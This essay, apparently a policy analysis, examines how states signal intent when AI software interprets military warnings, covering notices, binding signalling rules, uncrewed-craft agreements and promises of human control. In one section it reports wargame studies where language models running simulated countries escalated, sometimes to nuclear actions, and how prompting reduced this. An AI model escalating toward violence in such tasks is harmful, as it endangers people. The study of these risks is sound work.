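Suppose the other side's software puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent before taking notices into account. If nine in ten harmless flights come with a notice, and attackers send a false one three times in ten, a notice lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. But attackers may learn that notices have this effect. Once they send them as often as everyone else, a notice leaves the estimate at 20 per cent.

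A digital signature can prove that a notice came from a particular defence ministry, which stops a hacker or a third country from forging one, but the ministry can still sign a false notice. Details that the reader can check are more useful. If a notice announces twelve bombers and a turning point, a thirteenth bomber, or one that flies past the turning point, shows at once that the notice was false. An attacker could still follow the announced plan until the last moment, so the turning point has to be far enough away to leave the defender time to respond.

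The notice also has to reach the person or software reading the radar. Norway gave notice of its 1995 research rocket launch, but the Russian radar crews never received it. Software can use a notice only if the notice is in a standard format and the software has an input for it. The published aircraft classifiers have no such input.

A hotline lets leaders ask what an act meant, but it only helps if people use it well and in time. In October 1973 the Americans raised their alert about six hours before they sent the accompanying letter, and Nixon's later hotline message misquoted the sentence that had caused the trouble. A hotline is useless when weapons are exchanging fire every ten seconds, unless something makes them stop.

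### Committing to a rule for signalling

The model by Sawada and colleagues, published in September 2026, has a state decide how it will signal before the crisis begins:

1. The state adopts a rule that links each level of resolve to a particular act. It does this before it knows how much it will care about the territory in a future dispute, and the adversary learns the rule.
2. A crisis begins, and the state finds out how resolute it is.
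3. A law or an automated procedure makes it carry out the matching act.
4. The adversary sees the act and decides whether to challenge.
5. If the adversary challenges, the state is still free to fight or give way.

The American DEFCON system already links threat levels to planned, costly measures. An automated procedure could go further, for example by issuing warnings that trigger costly measures, or by using up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone.

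A binding rule can make signalling much less costly. Suppose the earlier defender, who values the territory at 10 if resolute and 2 if not, has a 70 per cent chance of being resolute. An ordinary costly signal must cost at least 2 to deter an irresolute imitator, so its expected cost is 1.4. Under a binding rule, an act costing 0.1 is enough. The expected cost is 0.07 if the rule assigns the act to the resolute defender and 0.03 if it assigns it to the irresolute one, so the rule with the lowest expected cost sometimes reverses the signal's usual meaning.

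The main result is that a defending state whose leaders would suffer little for breaking a public promise does better on average with a signalling rule than with public promises, and war is less likely. Compared with ordinary costly signals, the rule saves money but does not prevent any additional wars. If leaders would suffer heavily for breaking a promise, the defending state still does better with the promise.

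All of this assumes that the challenger knows the rule, sees the act clearly and draws the right conclusion. The challenger in the earlier example attacks unless it is at least about 91 per cent sure that the defender will resist. Suppose its software confuses the two acts one time in ten. After a reading of "resolute", the challenger is 95 per cent sure and stays away, so war breaks out only in the 7 per cent of cases where the software misreads a resolute defender. If the software is wrong one time in five, the challenger is only 90 per cent sure after the same reading. If it knows this error rate, it attacks whatever it sees, and war follows in 70 per cent of cases.

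The least costly distinguishable act may also be the easiest to confuse with something else. Sawada and colleagues recognise that adversaries may misinterpret acts that are too similar, and leave the problem to later research. A state that expects software to read its signal should probably choose a more distinctive act than the model's optimum, even at a higher cost. An act with a cost of 0.5 would still be much less costly than the ordinary signal.

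They also leave open what happens if a government can change the rule or override the procedure. This seems the harder problem, because somebody has to enter the government's level of resolve into the procedure, and an irresolute government has a strong incentive to enter a false one.

### Changing what the software reports

Designers could add a "display" label to intent classifiers, like the "signal" label in the earlier bomber example. An attacker might imitate a display, so the software should also report the chance of an attack, to ensure that the "display" label never cancels an alarm by itself.

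Staff who consult a language model can expose some of its uncertainty by asking the same question several times and showing the officer every answer, though answers that agree can still be wrong. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, at least four of five runs agreed on 67 per cent of the escalation prompts, so an officer would have seen a clear split on the other third.

Users can also change a model's settings and instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They adapted the design of the 2024 study *Escalation Risks*, in which eight AI-run countries choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

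| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to think about balancing its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten unmodified runs. The countries still escalated over the two weeks, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

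Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support this, because it used one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims or understood one another. Of the changes tested, only the research summary included a warning about adversaries misinterpreting actions, and it had the smallest effect.

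A model prompted to consider de-escalation may respond more mildly to everything. If a prompt halves the software's likelihood of retaliating, it halves the number of warnings that lead to a clash, but also the number of real attacks that meet a response. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games without a deadline show that such mildness can lead to defeat.

Tests therefore need to measure both kinds of error, using real attacks, feints, warnings and gestures of restraint whose planners have recorded what they meant. If software classifies none of 60 gestures of restraint as attacks, its true error rate on such gestures is probably below 5 per cent. Jensen and colleagues' advice for testing language models also applies. They recommend repeating each question, shuffling the answers, swapping the countries, and checking whether the list omits an answer that the model would choose over those offered.

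The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to draw up standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI, and to plan a national-security test range. Its public text does not mention escalation or an adversary's signals, so someone would have to add them to the tests. Even a good test is limited because testers stage the feints, while a real adversary can study the software and adapt.

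### Holding fire and choosing a quieter response

A weapon that holds fire by default shoots only at something that is almost certainly an attack, such as a missile heading for a ship, and a person decides all other cases. This default suits uncrewed craft best because waiting too long usually means losing only the drone, while on a crewed ship people may die.

An adversary that knows the rule can exploit it by harassing drones without fear of being shot at. CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) recounts how, in March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, destroying the drone. But holding fire gives people time to choose a response, and a government may well prefer losing a few drones to letting them start a battle.

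Armed forces can also avoid making a visible move in response to an uncertain warning. In the RSIS commentary on warning and understanding, Dennis Phua suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Will others see the response? Can it be reversed if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it limit later choices before the meaning of the warning is clear?

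For the officer in the earlier Taiwan example, the answers might be:

| Response | Visible | Reversible | Binding | Limits later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask analysts to check another source | No | Yes | No | No |
| Quietly call crews back to base | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Disperse aircraft to other airfields | Yes | Yes, but China may already have reacted | No | Somewhat |
| Publicly promise to resist a blockade by force | Yes | Only at a political price | Yes | Yes |

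These distinctions affect how much evidence the officer needs. In the earlier calculation, an alert that might provoke a war was worthwhile only if the chance of attack exceeded about 5 per cent. A precaution that China couldn't see would be worthwhile above about 1 per cent, if it protected his forces equally well. If the chance is 3 per cent, he should therefore call back the crews but leave the aircraft where they are.

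Hidden precautions can also backfire if the other side detects them, as the Chinese missile movement did in the 2014 Pentagon game. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater danger. His questions help an officer choose among responses, but not judge how likely an attack is.

### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The Russian fighter's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated the agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Other rules have similar gaps. Some require lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

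CNAS, the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposes that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed craft. They would also agree on:

- standard signals and communications for these craft;
- a way for a craft to indicate that its operators have lost control of it;
- possible zones that armed uncrewed craft would stay out of;
- a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

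A loss-of-control signal could have saved the stray Chinese drone in the earlier Taiwan example. But an attacker could send the same signal from an armed drone, so the defender should treat it as a reason to wait only while the drone is too far away to do serious harm.

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, examined such rules in a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution. In the game, set six years in the future, an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to join or broke its word.

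Shugart argues that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. As Breaking Defense explains, a careful driver can still meet a reckless one, but has fewer accidents than if both are reckless. This is a good argument about accidents, but it applies less to deterrent signals, which a state sends to make the other side feel some danger. CNAS itself reports, based on scenario exercises, that such rules may not work in a full-blown crisis.

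The rules would matter more as uncrewed forces grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. These pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they don't cover how states interpret signals. A president who keeps the promise could still order a launch because software mistook a warning for an attack.

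American policy on conventional weapons has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. According to the department, it requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have performed well under realistic conditions. It is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, but that most proposals for such weapons had to pass a demanding review by senior officials.

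In June 2026 the White House ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days (by 3 September) and reviewed every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A Senate committee has put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

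CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the updated directive should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This would bring more software that interprets signals under review, but it would leave out a program that only tells a commander what an exercise means, because that program doesn't select or attack anything.

Other states would also struggle to verify these promises, because autonomy settings are as hard to check from outside as they were in the RAND game. The categories are also unsettled. Just Security points out that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", so two governments could each keep a promise by their own definition and accuse the other of breaking it.

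Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. Radar can show whether a drone kept its distance, whatever program was flying it. A promise of human control is still worth making, since a government has its own reasons to keep it, but an adversary would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

### What clarity costs

Notices, signalling rules and standard signals all require a state to be clearer, but some threats work because they are vague. A state can reduce this conflict by being exact about what it is doing now and vague about what it would do later. For example, the United States could announce how many bombers will fly near Taiwan, and where they will turn back, without revealing whether it would fight for the island.

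A threat that leaves something to chance is different, because making it safer also weakens it. The challenger in the earlier example would gain 4 by seizing an island and lose 100 in a nuclear war, so a 5 per cent risk of war deters it. If notices and hotlines reduce the risk to 3 per cent, seizing the island becomes worthwhile.

A signalling rule gives up even more ambiguity, because it reveals in every crisis whether the state would fight. Suppose the challenger in the territorial dispute thinks the defender is 95 per cent likely to be resolute. If the defender does nothing, the challenger stays away, and the defender's average payoff is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. If the defender follows a signalling rule, the challenger takes the territory whenever the defender is irresolute, and the defender's average payoff is at most 9.5.

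Sawada and colleagues reach a more favourable result partly because the challengers in their model differ in how much they want the territory. Some would attack a defender who was 95 per cent likely to fight, but not one who was certain to, so removing the remaining doubt deters them. A state with a single rival whose ambitions it knows well may have no such challengers to deter and could do better by staying silent.
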